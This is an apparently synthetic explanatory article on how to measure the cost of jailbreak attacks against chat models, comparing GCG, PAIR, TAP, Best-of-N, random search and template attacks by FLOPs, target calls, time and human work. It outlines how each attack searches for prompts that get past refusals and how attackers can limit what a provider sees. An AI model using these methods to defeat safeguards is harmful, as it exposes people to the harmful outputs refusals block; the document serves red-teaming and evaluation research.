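# Measuring the cost of jailbreak attacks: computation, target calls, money and human effort

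## How jailbreak attacks work and where each spends its effort

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for a phishing email or help with a weapon. A jailbreak attack is an attempt to get the answer anyway by changing the input. Users began trading such inputs soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Researchers have since automated the work, largely to test how well the safeguards hold. They usually report only an attack's success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

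Attacks with the same success rate can require very different resources. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reports a 98% success rate against the open model Vicuna-13B for both GCG and the paper's own attack, TAP. GCG is a gradient-based search for odd-looking strings of text, while TAP uses a second language model to write the prompts. TAP needed about a dozen replies from Vicuna per request, and someone who reaches all the models through APIs can run it without a GPU. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCG at its default settings takes nearly two hours per request on a data-centre GPU. PAIR, the simpler attack on which TAP builds, took 34 seconds and about three cents in API fees in the same paper.

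GCG and TAP rank equally by success rate. An attacker who can pay for API access but has no GPU would rank them differently, as would one who has many GPUs but whose account the provider would close after fifty suspicious messages. Comparing the attacks therefore requires knowing which resources each one uses at every step.

### Terms

The target model is the model under attack. Some attacks also use an attacker model, a second language model that writes or rewrites prompts. A judge (a model, a person or a simple rule) decides whether the target's response counts as a success. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes the task as a search. Given a harmful request R, the attacker looks for a prompt P such that the judge counts the target's response to P as a success. All the attacks below search for P, and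 the search uses most of their resources.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the search ends well. It depends on the budget, the cap on what the attack may use. One natural cap is the number of target calls, meaning responses that the target generates, refusals included. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, define the success rate at a budget of B target calls as

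$$\mathrm{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(B)$$

where n is the number of requests and s_i(B) is 1 if any of the first B responses to request i passes the judge, and 0 otherwise. By construction the figure can only rise with B, so a success rate without a budget is half a measurement.

The judges that decide whether an attack succeeded differ in price and error rate. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of stock phrases, mostly apologies and refusals. This check needs no model call and costs almost nothing. Chao and colleagues compared a similar rule with several model judges on 100 prompt-response pairs that three experts had labelled. The rule wrongly counted 23% of the responses that were not jailbreaks as successes, compared with 16% for GPT-4 and 7% for Llama Guard,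 an open safety classifier. Llama Guard also missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, but the team chose it because they considered false successes the worse error.

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want an answer to one question, or a prompt that works on any question. White-box attackers have the model's weights and can compute gradients through it, while black-box attackers see only inputs and outputs. Some attackers fall between the two because their API also returns the probabilities of the next token (a word or a piece of one).

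### Searching with gradients

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is the standard white-box attack. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) add a 20-token suffix to the unchanged harmful request, then alter the suffix to make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying.

Each step begins with a backward pass, which computes gradients through the model to estimate roughly how much each possible token swap would help. The program then randomly picks 512 of the promising swaps, tests each with a forward pass (running the model on the altered text), and keeps the best one. The program runs 500 of these steps.

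The attack is named after the gradient, but computing the gradient accounts for very little of the total computation. A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, and each step has one backward pass and 512 tests, each of which is a forward pass. Zou and colleagues call these forward evaluations "by far the dominant computation". A full run takes 256,000 of them per request. The model generates no response during these tests, so they are not target calls as defined above, although Chao and colleagues count them as queries.

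How much computation GCG needs depends heavily on its settings. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran it with 128 candidates per step for at most ten steps, or at most 1,280 tests per request, which is 1/200 of the original number.

GCG cannot run directly on a closed model, because the attacker needs the model's weights to compute gradients. Zou and colleagues got round this by optimising one suffix on open models, over 25 harmful requests at once, and then sending the finished suffix to GPT-4, Claude and others. The optimisation ran entirely on the open models, and the closed target received only a handful of calls per request. A suffix that works across most requests is a universal jailbreak. The attacker's effort has a fixed part, spent once to find the suffix, and a marginal part for each new request, which here is close to zero.

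### Letting a second model write the prompts

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) needs only black-box access. An attacker model drafts a prompt, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, response and score, then drafts a new prompt. Each step therefore uses one attacker call, one target call and one judge call.

In PAIR, calls to the attacker model are longer than calls to the target, because the attacker model reads the whole history of the exchange and writes an assessment along with each new prompt, while the target receives only the current prompt. Chao and colleagues found that most successes come at the first or second attempt, so by default they run 30 conversations of up to three steps each, which caps a request at 90 target calls. PAIR also requires some human work, since people wrote the instructions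 and examples that the attacker model follows.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) turns PAIR's single line into a tree. In each round:

1. The attacker model writes four variations of every surviving prompt.
2. The judge discards those that have drifted away from the original request.
3. The target responds to the rest, and the judge scores the responses.
4. The ten best prompts go through to the next round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

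With a full tree, a round takes 40 attacker calls, 40 judge calls for pruning, and then up to 40 target calls, each followed by another judge call. The attack can make at most 400 target calls per request, but Mehrotra and colleagues often needed fewer than 30 on average because the search stops at the first success.

Without the pruning of off-topic prompts, TAP's average number of target calls against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.5 to 55.4. But each pruning check requires a call to a judge model, so part of the saving is work moved from the target to the judge. Whether pruning helps the attacker depends on whether target calls or judge calls are scarcer.

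### Sampling, and texts that people wrote earlier

Best-of-N is a simple attack that uses no attacker model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly change the spelling and capitalisation of a request, send it, and repeat until a response passes the judge or the number of draws reaches N. Producing a variant takes almost no computation, and the attack needs neither gradients nor token probabilities.

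The attack spends its effort mostly on target calls. With N at 10,000 and 159 requests, a run against one model could take up to 1.59 million calls. The real number is lower because most successes come early. On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of successes came within the first 100 draws. The attack also needs a way to detect successes, so GPT-4o graded every response and the researchers then read all those it flagged. The draws are independent, so an attacker can send them all at once if the provider's rate limits allow it.

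Luck plays a large part. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful text prompt again, it worked only about 30% of the time. The arithmetic of repeated draws appears in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026). Suppose that M draws for one request are on file and k of them succeeded. The chance that N of these draws, picked at random, include at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

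With two successes in 100 draws, a budget of 10 gives a 19% chance of success and a budget of 50 gives 75%. Averaging the formula over all requests gives the success rate at every budget up to M from a single long run. This is a valid estimate of what an attacker would achieve only if the draws are really different attempts, so either the prompt must vary or the target (or its defence) must respond with some randomness. Otherwise, each repeated call uses up budget but returns the same response.

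Template attacks insert the request into a fixed text, so they can run out of prompts to try. CodeAttack, for instance, wraps the request in computer code. He et al. ran each of its eight templates once per request with the target's randomness switched off, which left nothing more to try after eight calls. Running the attack involves no search, only a few target calls and judging the responses.

When an attack uses jailbreak prompts shared online, other people have already done the work of finding them. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that circulated online between December 2022 and December 2023. They averaged 555 tokens and came from 803 user accounts. Most accounts shared only one prompt, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where users uploaded reusable templates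 and voted them up or down according to whether they worked. In effect, the voters ran a large, unpaid and unrecorded search, and researchers who take the top templates get its results without doing the work. Chao and colleagues, who used ten of the site's most successful templates for comparison, acknowledge that this introduces a strong selection bias.

### Random search, a case in between

Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack belongs to several of these families. They start with their own template, add a 25-token suffix, and change a few tokens at a random position. They keep the change only if it raises the probability of a chosen first word in the reply. Each trial needs one forward pass and no gradient.

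The limit is 10,000 trials per run and ten restarts, though one run is usually enough. Ten thousand forward passes is many more than PAIR uses, but about 4% of GCG's default. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 4,000 trials took 20.9 minutes on one GPU. Most requests needed fewer than 200 trials when the search started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. The work of finding that suffix is again done once and spread over later uses.

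The kind of effort an attack takes depends on who runs the target. With an open model, the trials use computation on the attacker's own machine. OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, so the team could attack GPT-4 models in the same way, but each trial was a call to the target that the provider could see. Anthropic's API returned no probabilities, so the team had to use other methods for Claude.

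The share of the work done by people also varies by target. The team tuned the rules in their template one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the template was enough against that model without any search. For GPT-4o, they wrote a separate version by hand and still needed the search for the requests where the template alone failed.

Other attacks deliberately combine families. Hughes and colleagues put a long prepared text of example exchanges before each request, then ran Best-of-N as before. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this cut the draws needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. The text saved more than 5,000 target calls per request, but the count of draws doesn't include the resources the text itself required.

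### The families side by side

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran every attack on the same type of GPU, with at most ten steps on each of 200 requests. A run of a template attack or PAIR took half an hour to an hour of GPU time, while a run of GCG took three to ten hours. The gap is usually wider, because GCG's settings in these runs were a small fraction of their original values.

The marks in each column below compare the attacks on a single request, with each attack run to the limit set by its designers. Computation includes every model involved, whoever owns the hardware. Human work means writing prompts in advance and excludes programming. The row for random search assumes a closed target behind an API. Judge calls have no column because every attack needs some form of judging.

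| Attack | Computation | Target calls | Attacker calls | Time | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | heavy | light | none | heavy | none |
| PAIR | light | light | heavy | light | light |
| TAP | light | light | heavy | light | light |
| Best-of-N | heavy | heavy | none | light | none |
| Random search | heavy | heavy | none | heavy | light |
| Template attack | light | light | none | light | heavy |

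## The case for counting computation

The table gives GCG a heavy mark for computation and PAIR a heavy mark for attacker calls, but marks like "heavy" and "light" can't be added into a total or used to weigh an attacker call against a gradient step. That requires a common unit. One candidate is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Reading a prompt, writing a reply and computing a gradient can all be measured in FLOPs, and the numbers are so large that researchers usually count in TFLOP (10^12 FLOPs). Ehghaghi and colleagues make the fullest case for measuring an attacker's effort this way.

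### The argument for FLOPs

Ehghaghi and colleagues start from how security engineers rate other systems. An attacker could break a cipher with a 128-bit key by trying every key, but this could take 2^128 attempts, far more than is feasible. Engineers call the effort an attacker must spend the system's work factor, and Ehghaghi and colleagues want a similar figure for language models. They imagine two models that receive the same request for a defamatory article. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If the attacker is allowed ten attempts, the success rate is 100% against both models, although the second takes ten times as much work to break. If attackers weigh effort against gain, a developer can deter them by making a harmful answer take more work than it is worth to them, even if the model can still be broken.

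The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a cipher's work factor is the computation required by the best known attack, whereas a FLOP count for GCG or PAIR covers only that one attack. Another attack may need less computation, so the count is at most an upper limit on the work factor. Ehghaghi and colleagues concede that attacks built around a model's particular defences would probably have tightened their estimates. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, who counted FLOPs earlier in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2025), warn that a defence can look robust merely because attacking it takes so much computation.

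FLOPs also stay the same from one machine to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the choice of GPU, low-level code and batch size can change an attack's running time by orders of magnitude without making the attack any harder or easier. Researchers who study how models improve with scale count FLOPs for the same reason. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that some teams tune their code for speed and others for memory, and that counting FLOPs limits how much this distorts a comparison.

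Counting FLOPs also covers every part of an attack. TAP's pruning reduces the number of target calls but requires judge calls, which a FLOP count includes and a count of target calls leaves out.

Finally, Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that the quantities defenders care about in practice can be calculated from FLOPs. Energy, GPU-hours and dollars per successful attack each equal the FLOP count times a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract. Attacks would then rank in the same order by all of these measures, but only if each factor is the same for every attack compared. Critics object most strongly to this assumption.

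### What one step costs

When a language model processes a token, it multiplies each of its parameters by some value and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation, gives the same ratio for many kinds of layer. A forward pass through a model with N parameters on a text of L tokens therefore costs about

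$$C_{\text{fwd}} \approx 2NL$$

This leaves out some operations whose number grows with the square of the text's length, but they add little for texts of up to a few thousand tokens.

Epoch AI found that the backward pass takes close to twice as much computation as the forward pass in typical deep networks, with extremes of 1:1 and 3:1. The usual ratio comes from training, where the backward pass computes gradients for the parameters as well as for the values flowing through the network. An attacker needs gradients only for the input. For that case, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) counts only 2NL, the same as a forward pass. Ehghaghi and colleagues err on the high side, counting the gradient as three forward passes, two for the backward pass and one for GCG's extra bookkeeping. The disagreement hardly matters, because when they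 varied the figure from two to four, the computation for a GCG step on their larger models changed by about 1%.

The bill for any attack is then a sum of such terms. Let N with a subscript T, A or J be the number of parameters of the target, attacker model or judge, and let L be the number of tokens each one handles. A step of a template attack consists of one response from the target and one verdict:

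$$c_{\text{template}} = 2N_T L_T + 2N_J L_J$$

PAIR adds a call to the attacker model:

$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = c_{\text{template}} + 2N_A L_A$$

GCG needs no attacker model, but it tests K candidates and computes a gradient, each time on the request plus the suffix, whose joint length is L_S:

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (K+3)\cdot 2N_T L_S + c_{\text{template}}$$

The last term is there because Ehghaghi and colleagues have the target generate a response after every GCG step, so they can stop at the first success. The original attack generates a response only at the end.

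### A worked bill

Suppose that the target has 8 billion parameters and writes responses of 250 tokens. The judge also has 8 billion parameters and reads 2,000 tokens, since it receives instructions along with the request and the response. PAIR's attacker model has 7 billion parameters and handles 1,000 tokens. The response and judge lengths are close to the averages that Ehghaghi and colleagues state for their experiments. GCG runs at its original setting of 512 candidates per step, on 100 tokens of request and suffix. In TFLOP, one step costs:

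| Attack | Candidate tests and gradient | Target's response | Attacker model | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 36 |
| PAIR | 0 | 4 | 14 | 32 | 50 |
| GCG | 824 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 824 |

GCG's original 500 steps take 412,000 TFLOP, or about 4 × 10^17 FLOPs. Generating and judging one response at the end adds almost nothing, and doing so after every step would add only about 4%. Twenty steps of PAIR take 1,000 TFLOP, or 10^15 FLOPs, so GCG uses roughly 400 times as much computation. If PAIR used all 90 of its target calls, GCG would still use about 90 times as much. Counting target calls instead reverses the order, because GCG needs only one response and PAIR needs twenty.

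The judge accounts for 64% of PAIR's computation and 89% of the template attack's. The target, the model being tested, accounts for 8% of PAIR's. Replacing the judge with a list of refusal phrases would cut a PAIR step from 50 TFLOP to 18 and a template step from 36 to 4. PAIR would then use 4.5 times as much computation per step as the template attack, instead of 1.4 times. Two teams could therefore run identical attacks on the same target and publish quite different ratios because one of them used a bigger judge.

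The formulas also omit the computation the target uses to read the prompt. They count only the computation it uses to write its response, whereas Beyer and colleagues count both. The omission is small for a one-line request. But the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected online averaged 555 tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter target would use 8.9 TFLOP to read a prompt of that length, more than twice what it would use to write its reply.

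Beyer and colleagues' measurements provide a check on this calculation. They measured 330 TFLOP for a GCG step with 512 candidates on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, well below the 824 in the table. Their count allows for caching, which lets the model skip text that stays the same from one candidate to the next, and this probably explains most of the difference. A PAIR step with a 13-billion-parameter attacker model took 97 TFLOP. At those rates, 500 steps of GCG would take about 85 times as much computation as 20 steps of PAIR. The two estimates of the gap differ by a factor of five, but both are large.

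### What a common unit makes visible

When every part of an attack is measured in FLOPs, researchers can ask how an attacker should divide a compute budget. Beyer and colleagues treat an attack as a choice between improving the prompt and sampling more responses to the current prompt, within a fixed total of FLOPs. They ran five attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They sampled many responses to every intermediate prompt, whereas most earlier studies had taken one response to the finished prompt.

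Generating a 256-token response took 3.8 TFLOP, so a single GCG step used as much computation as about 87 responses. Stopping the search early and sampling 100 to 200 responses often matched the usual results, in the best cases with a hundredth of the computation. At equal FLOPs, the extra sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. Counting only target calls would have hidden this tradeoff, because it would show the added responses but not the computation saved by stopping early.

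But their compute budget omits the judge, and a person or model must read all those responses to find the harmful one. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reads 2,000 tokens would raise the computation per draw from about 4 TFLOP to 36. One GCG step would then use as much computation as about nine draws instead of 87. Sampling might still be more efficient, but by a much smaller margin.

### Risk-compute curves

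Ehghaghi and colleagues turn the step costs into a curve. The vertical axis shows the risk, which is the success rate ASR@B from before. The horizontal axis shows the average computation that the attack has used per request by that point:

$$\bar{C}(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{t=1}^{\min(B,\,t_i)} c_t$$

Here c_t is the cost of step t, and t_i is the step at which the attack first succeeds on request i. If the attack never succeeds on a request, it uses all B steps. Each step contains one target call, so B limits both steps and target calls.

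Take four requests and a template attack at 36 TFLOP per step. The attack succeeds on one request at the first step, on another at the second and on another at the fourth, and it never succeeds on the last. As the budget grows, the curve passes through these points:

| Steps allowed | Risk | Average TFLOP per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 36 |
| 2 | 50% | 63 |
| 3 | 50% | 81 |
| 4 | 75% | 99 |

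C@0.5 is the average computation at the smallest budget where the risk reaches one half. In the example it is 63 TFLOP. If the risk never reaches one half within the budget, C@0.5 is infinite. The one-half threshold is a convention, and an evaluator who worries about rarer failures could choose 10%.

C@0.5 averages computation over all the requests, including those that failed, so it isn't the computation needed for one successful jailbreak. In the example, the attacker used 252 TFLOP in total for two successes, or 126 TFLOP per success. The figure is also a little coarse, because Ehghaghi and colleagues checked the risk only at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps.

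Average efficiency (AE) summarises the whole curve. It is the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computation on the horizontal axis:

$$\mathrm{AE} = \frac{1}{\bar{C}(B_{\max})}\int \mathrm{ASR@}B \; d\bar{C}(B)$$

In the example, the area from the first step to the fourth is 30.4, and dividing by 99 gives an average efficiency (AE) of 0.31. AE is most useful when C@0.5 cannot compare attacks. On one model, neither GCG nor PAIR reached a risk of one half, so both had an infinite C@0.5, but PAIR's AE was seven times GCG's. The published formula divides risk times computation by computation, which gives a pure number, but the paper reports AE in units of risk per TFLOP, so the reported values must include a further division that the formula lacks.

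Both measures need careful interpretation when the models being compared differ in size. Each pass through a larger model takes more computation, so C@0.5 can rise with size even if attacks succeed after the same number of attempts. An attacker does have to supply that extra computation, but it is misleading as evidence that the larger model refuses more reliably. Beyer and colleagues divide FLOPs by the number of parameters when they compare models.

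### A gap between the formulas and the results

An attack must take at least one step to succeed, so C@0.5 cannot be lower than the computation needed for one step. At the average lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues state, one step of the template attack on an 8-billion-parameter target takes about 36 TFLOP. Yet they report a C@0.5 of 9.2 TFLOP for that attack on Tulu3-Base, which is a model of that size.

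According to an appendix, the team cut the judge's input to 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the response, which may explain part of the discrepancy. With the instructions, this makes roughly 1,000 tokens, half the stated average. The computation per step would then fall to about 20 TFLOP, still more than double the published figure. The team also ran the judge in a compressed 4-bit form, which saves memory but doesn't change the count of 2NL.

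The other two attacks show a similar gap. On the same model, PAIR should need at least 50 TFLOP, but its C@0.5 is 11.2. GCG, with the 128 candidates per step used in these experiments, should need at least 246 TFLOP, but its C@0.5 is 59.3. A shorter judge input would explain little of the gap for GCG, because the judge accounts for only a small part of its computation. The paper does not explain the rest.

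All three published values are about a quarter of what the formulas predict, which suggests a single cause, perhaps in how the team counted parameters or tokens. If so, the comparisons between attacks still hold. By the formulas, GCG uses 6.8 times as much computation per step as a template, and the published values for Tulu3-Base differ by a factor of 6.4. The absolute figures in TFLOP are less reliable, and converting them into dollars or GPU-hours would carry over the error.

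### Equal FLOPs, unequal time

Two attacks with the same FLOP count can take very different amounts of time. A model writes a reply one token at a time, and for each token the GPU must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. GCG's candidates can go through the model in large batches, so that one fetch serves many of them. A FLOP in GCG's search therefore tends to take less time than a FLOP in PAIR's conversation. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, sampling, saves as much time as it saves FLOPs only if the attacker generates many responses at once and uses other techniques to get around the memory bottleneck.

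Even in more ordinary uses, the conversion factor varies. Epoch AI found that most of the networks it measured used between 30% and 75% of a GPU's theoretical capacity. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which is not about jailbreaking, an extra adversarial step raised the theoretical FLOPs of training by about 66% but the training time by much less.

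Caching is a separate problem because it changes the FLOP count itself. The formula 2NL applies when a model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens as it writes. With a prompt of 100 tokens and a reply of 250, the model then processes about 350 tokens in all. Without the stored results, it would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token, for a total of about 56,000. The FLOP count therefore depends on the software, though not on the chip, and a published count means little unless the paper states what the attacker's code stores and reuses.

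Some of an attack's running time comes from steps that must happen in order. PAIR needs the target's last reply before it can write the next prompt, while Best-of-N can draw its samples in parallel. An attacker with many GPUs could therefore finish a large Best-of-N run sooner than a PAIR conversation that uses the same number of FLOPs.

Ehghaghi and colleagues list memory bandwidth, latency and parallelism among the limits of their measure. They borrow the idea of a work factor from cryptographers, who make the same criticism of their own field. *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* calls the usual practice of counting operations "very processor-centric" and looks for a way to combine the number of steps with the amount of memory.

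The choice between FLOPs and hours matters less when the gap between attacks is large. Chao and colleagues' running times for GCG and PAIR differ by a factor of about 200. Their models and settings differed from those in the worked example, but the ratio falls between the 85 and the 400 that the two FLOP counts give. Either measure ranks attacks this far apart in the same order. But a modest difference in GPU use could reverse the order of a template step at 36 TFLOP and a PAIR step at 50. An evaluator can record both measures. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks on open models, logs FLOPs, elapsed time and the number of forward passes for every run, and it keeps the figures for finding a prompt separate from those for sampling responses to it.

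### Targets of unknown size

The formulas need the target's parameter count, which companies that sell access to closed models generally keep secret. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, an outsider would also need to know how many are used. He et al. therefore reject FLOPs as the sole scale for black-box attacks. Ehghaghi et al. tested no closed models. They used an open model as a stand-in to study whether suffixes transfer, and left closed frontier models to later work.

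Not knowing the target's size makes some attacks harder to measure than others. In the worked example, a PAIR step takes 46 TFLOP for the attacker model and the judge, plus half a TFLOP for every billion parameters in the target. The total is 96 TFLOP if the target has 100 billion parameters and 546 if it has a trillion. An evaluator who knows only this range can still say that PAIR uses far less computation than a default GCG run on an 8-billion-parameter model. Suffixes transferred from an open model are also little affected, since anyone can count the computation spent on that model. Best-of-N is affected most, because almost all of its computation apart from the judging happens inside the target. The judge's share is also a guess if the judge is a closed model, like the GPT-4o that Hughes and colleagues used.

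Some comparisons between attacks on a single closed target hold whatever the target's size. A PAIR step always takes more computation than a template step with a response of the same length, because it contains the same calls and one more. Comparisons between two closed targets are much weaker, because without knowing their sizes, nobody can tell whether a higher C@0.5 reflects better refusals or a bigger model.

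He and colleagues also object that FLOPs treat all computation alike, wherever it takes place. A default GCG run uses 412,000 TFLOP. At 36 TFLOP per attempt, the same computation would allow about 11,000 Best-of-N attempts on a target of the same size, slightly more than that attack's usual limit. But the provider of a closed target might see only a few messages from an attacker who transfers a GCG suffix, and thousands from one who uses Best-of-N.

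## The case for counting calls to the target model

The number of messages matters more to the provider than the computation behind them, so He et al. use the target call as their main unit for comparing black-box attacks. Their protocol, Fair-ASR, gives every attack the same number of target calls per request and then compares success rates. It records attacker calls separately and never converts them into target calls.

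### Three premises

He and colleagues give three reasons for counting calls to the target model. First, every black-box attack has to call the target, whereas only some use an attacker model, a judge or gradients. Second, access to the target is scarce, because providers set quotas and rate limits, and repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings, restrictions or a suspended account. Third, anyone can count a closed model's responses, but outsiders can only guess how many FLOPs it uses.

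All black-box attacks use calls to the target model, but calls needn't be the main resource that any of them uses. The case for counting calls rests mostly on their scarcity, which depends on who runs the model. Of the five targets in He and colleagues' main comparison, only GPT-4o is behind a real limit on calls. The other four have open weights, so an attacker could download them and call them a million times with nobody watching. For those four, the call budget imitates a limit that a deployed service might impose.

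Calls are easy to count, but they differ in how much computation they require. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 100 harmful requests with a public leaderboard, reports both calls and tokens. On a Llama 2 model, PAIR averaged 3.5 times as many calls per request as random search (88 against 25) but used only about 1.5 times as many tokens (29,000 against 20,000). With SmoothLLM, a defence included in the benchmark, each call by the attacker makes the provider run the model on ten altered copies of the prompt.

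### What counts as a call

Fair-ASR counts every response the target generates against the attack's budget, including refusals, failed generations and responses that a filter blocks. Ten samples from one API request count as ten, which matters for Best-of-N because He and colleagues ran it in batches of ten. Warm-up calls count too. AutoDAN-Turbo first builds a library of strategies over four rounds, and the target's responses in those rounds count against its budget. The search on a request ends when the judge accepts a response or the budget runs out.

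Without these rules, researchers could make an attack appear to need fewer calls by batching its samples or labeling its first hundred attempts "exploration". But the rules don't count work people did before the experiment. CodeAttack's developers presumably tested drafts of their eight templates on some model, and its count includes none of those calls. He et al. acknowledge that the protocol omits token use, API prices and the work of developing templates. It also doesn't yet cover attacks that take several turns of conversation.

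When an attack stops at the first accepted response, a larger call budget increases the chance that the judge will wrongly record a success. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless responses, independently each time. An attack that never works would then have a 63% chance of a recorded success within 100 calls, so a judge that is accurate enough for a budget of one call may be far too lenient for a budget of 100.

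### Three ways to average

Fair-ASR reports the success rate ASR@B at each budget B, and the order of the attacks changes with the budget. It also reports the average target calls (ATC):

$$\mathrm{ATC}_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(B)$$

Here c_i(B) is the number of the call on which the attack first succeeds on request i, or B if it never does. In the FLOP example, a template attack succeeded on three of the four requests, at the first, second and fourth steps, and failed on the last request. With a budget of four calls, the average is (1 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4, or 2.75 calls.

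The same number follows from the success rates alone:

$$\mathrm{ATC}_B = B - \sum_{b=1}^{B-1} \mathrm{ASR@}b$$

In the example this is 4 − (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 2.75. The average is therefore a summary of the success-rate curve and adds no new information, and two averages are comparable only at the same B. Multiplying 2.75 by 36 TFLOP per step gives the 99 TFLOP of the earlier example. If every step of an attack uses the same computation, FLOPs and calls give the same curve on different scales. The two measures can lead to different conclusions only in comparisons between attacks with different kinds of step or between targets of different sizes.

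Older papers often average differently. In their paper on PAIR, Chao and colleagues report queries per success, which leaves out the requests on which the attack failed. This can make a harder target look easier. PAIR needed 13.7 queries per success on Claude Instant and 23.7 on GPT-4, but it succeeded on 3% of requests against Claude Instant and 48% against GPT-4. If each failure counts as PAIR's full budget of 90 calls, the averages become about 88 for Claude Instant and 58 for GPT-4.

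The JailbreakBench leaderboard seems to use yet another definition, dividing all calls by the number of successes. It lists 2,205 "average queries" for PAIR on Llama 2, although the attack can make at most 90 calls per request. In the PAIR paper, the attack succeeded on 4 of 100 requests, and at about 88 calls per request this comes to 2,200 calls per success. The average over successful requests alone was 56 calls.

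So the same attack on the same model uses 56, 88 or 2,200 queries, depending on how they are counted. A successful search tends to take about 56 queries, but only an attacker who knows in advance which requests will succeed could plan around that figure. The attack needs 88 queries per request attempted and 2,200 per jailbreak obtained.

### What is a query in GCG?

Mehrotra and colleagues list 256,000 queries for GCG on Vicuna, compared with 11.8 for TAP and 14.7 for PAIR. They took the GCG figure from the PAIR paper, which counts each test of a candidate as a query. These tests don't produce a response, while each PAIR query produces a full one, so the column mixes two units.

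Papers differ in how they count GCG attacks. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) counts at most one unit per step. JailbreakBench lists 256,000 queries when GCG attacks an open model, but leaves the entry blank when the finished suffix is transferred to a GPT model, because Chao and colleagues found it unclear how to count transferred attacks. The leaderboard gives 12.8 million queries for GCG on Llama 2, which matches the total for 100 requests at 256,000 queries each, divided by two successes.

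For a default run on one request, the candidates for the "right" count are these:

| What one counts | GCG, default run | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate tests | 256,000 | How much searching did the attacker's hardware do? |
| Steps | 500 | How many operations had to happen one after another? |
| Responses generated | 1 | How many chances did the judge have to record a success? |
| Messages to the deployed system | 1 | How much could the provider see? |

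The last two rows match only because the original attack generates a single response at the end. If the attacker's code generates a response after every step, as in Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, the number of responses rises to as many as 500, but the provider still receives one message. Fair-ASR's definition of a target call doesn't specify where the target runs. With a closed model, every response requires a message to the provider, so the two counts are the same, but with open weights they can differ.

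An attacker who optimises on a private copy exposes only the final prompt. If the deployed system runs the same open model, that prompt should work about as well as it did in private, but it often fails against a different model. In the PAIR paper, 57% of the GCG prompts that succeeded on Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5, 4% worked on GPT-4, and none worked on either Claude model. A count of one call should therefore be reported with the success rate on the deployed model rather than the rate on Vicuna.

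Random search also tests candidates one by one, but against GPT-4 each test is a call that the provider can see. JailbreakBench records about 1,000 queries per request against GPT-4 and two against Vicuna. Chao and colleagues point out that both figures omit the earlier work on the template and the starting suffix. An evaluator therefore has to state where the model ran and when the counting began.

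Purely black-box comparisons also have this problem. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) defines a query as a call to either the target or the attacker model. This roughly doubles the count for PAIR, which calls each model once per step. For the paper's own attack, calls to GPT-4o-mini count when the model repairs badly formatted output but not when it serves as one of the judges. The resulting averages (7.9 queries for the new attack, 35.3 for PAIR) aren't comparable with Fair-ASR's counts of target calls.

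### One attempt against 392

A shared call budget also guards against comparing an attack that gets one attempt with an attack that gets many. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines the case of Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The attack's developers reported a success rate of 89% on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, against 31% for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

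They had tried 49 settings with eight responses each, or 392 responses per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got a single response to its final suffix. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response will yield at least one success in 392 tries with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which generates responses to 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG passes through and counts the attack as successful if any of them works.

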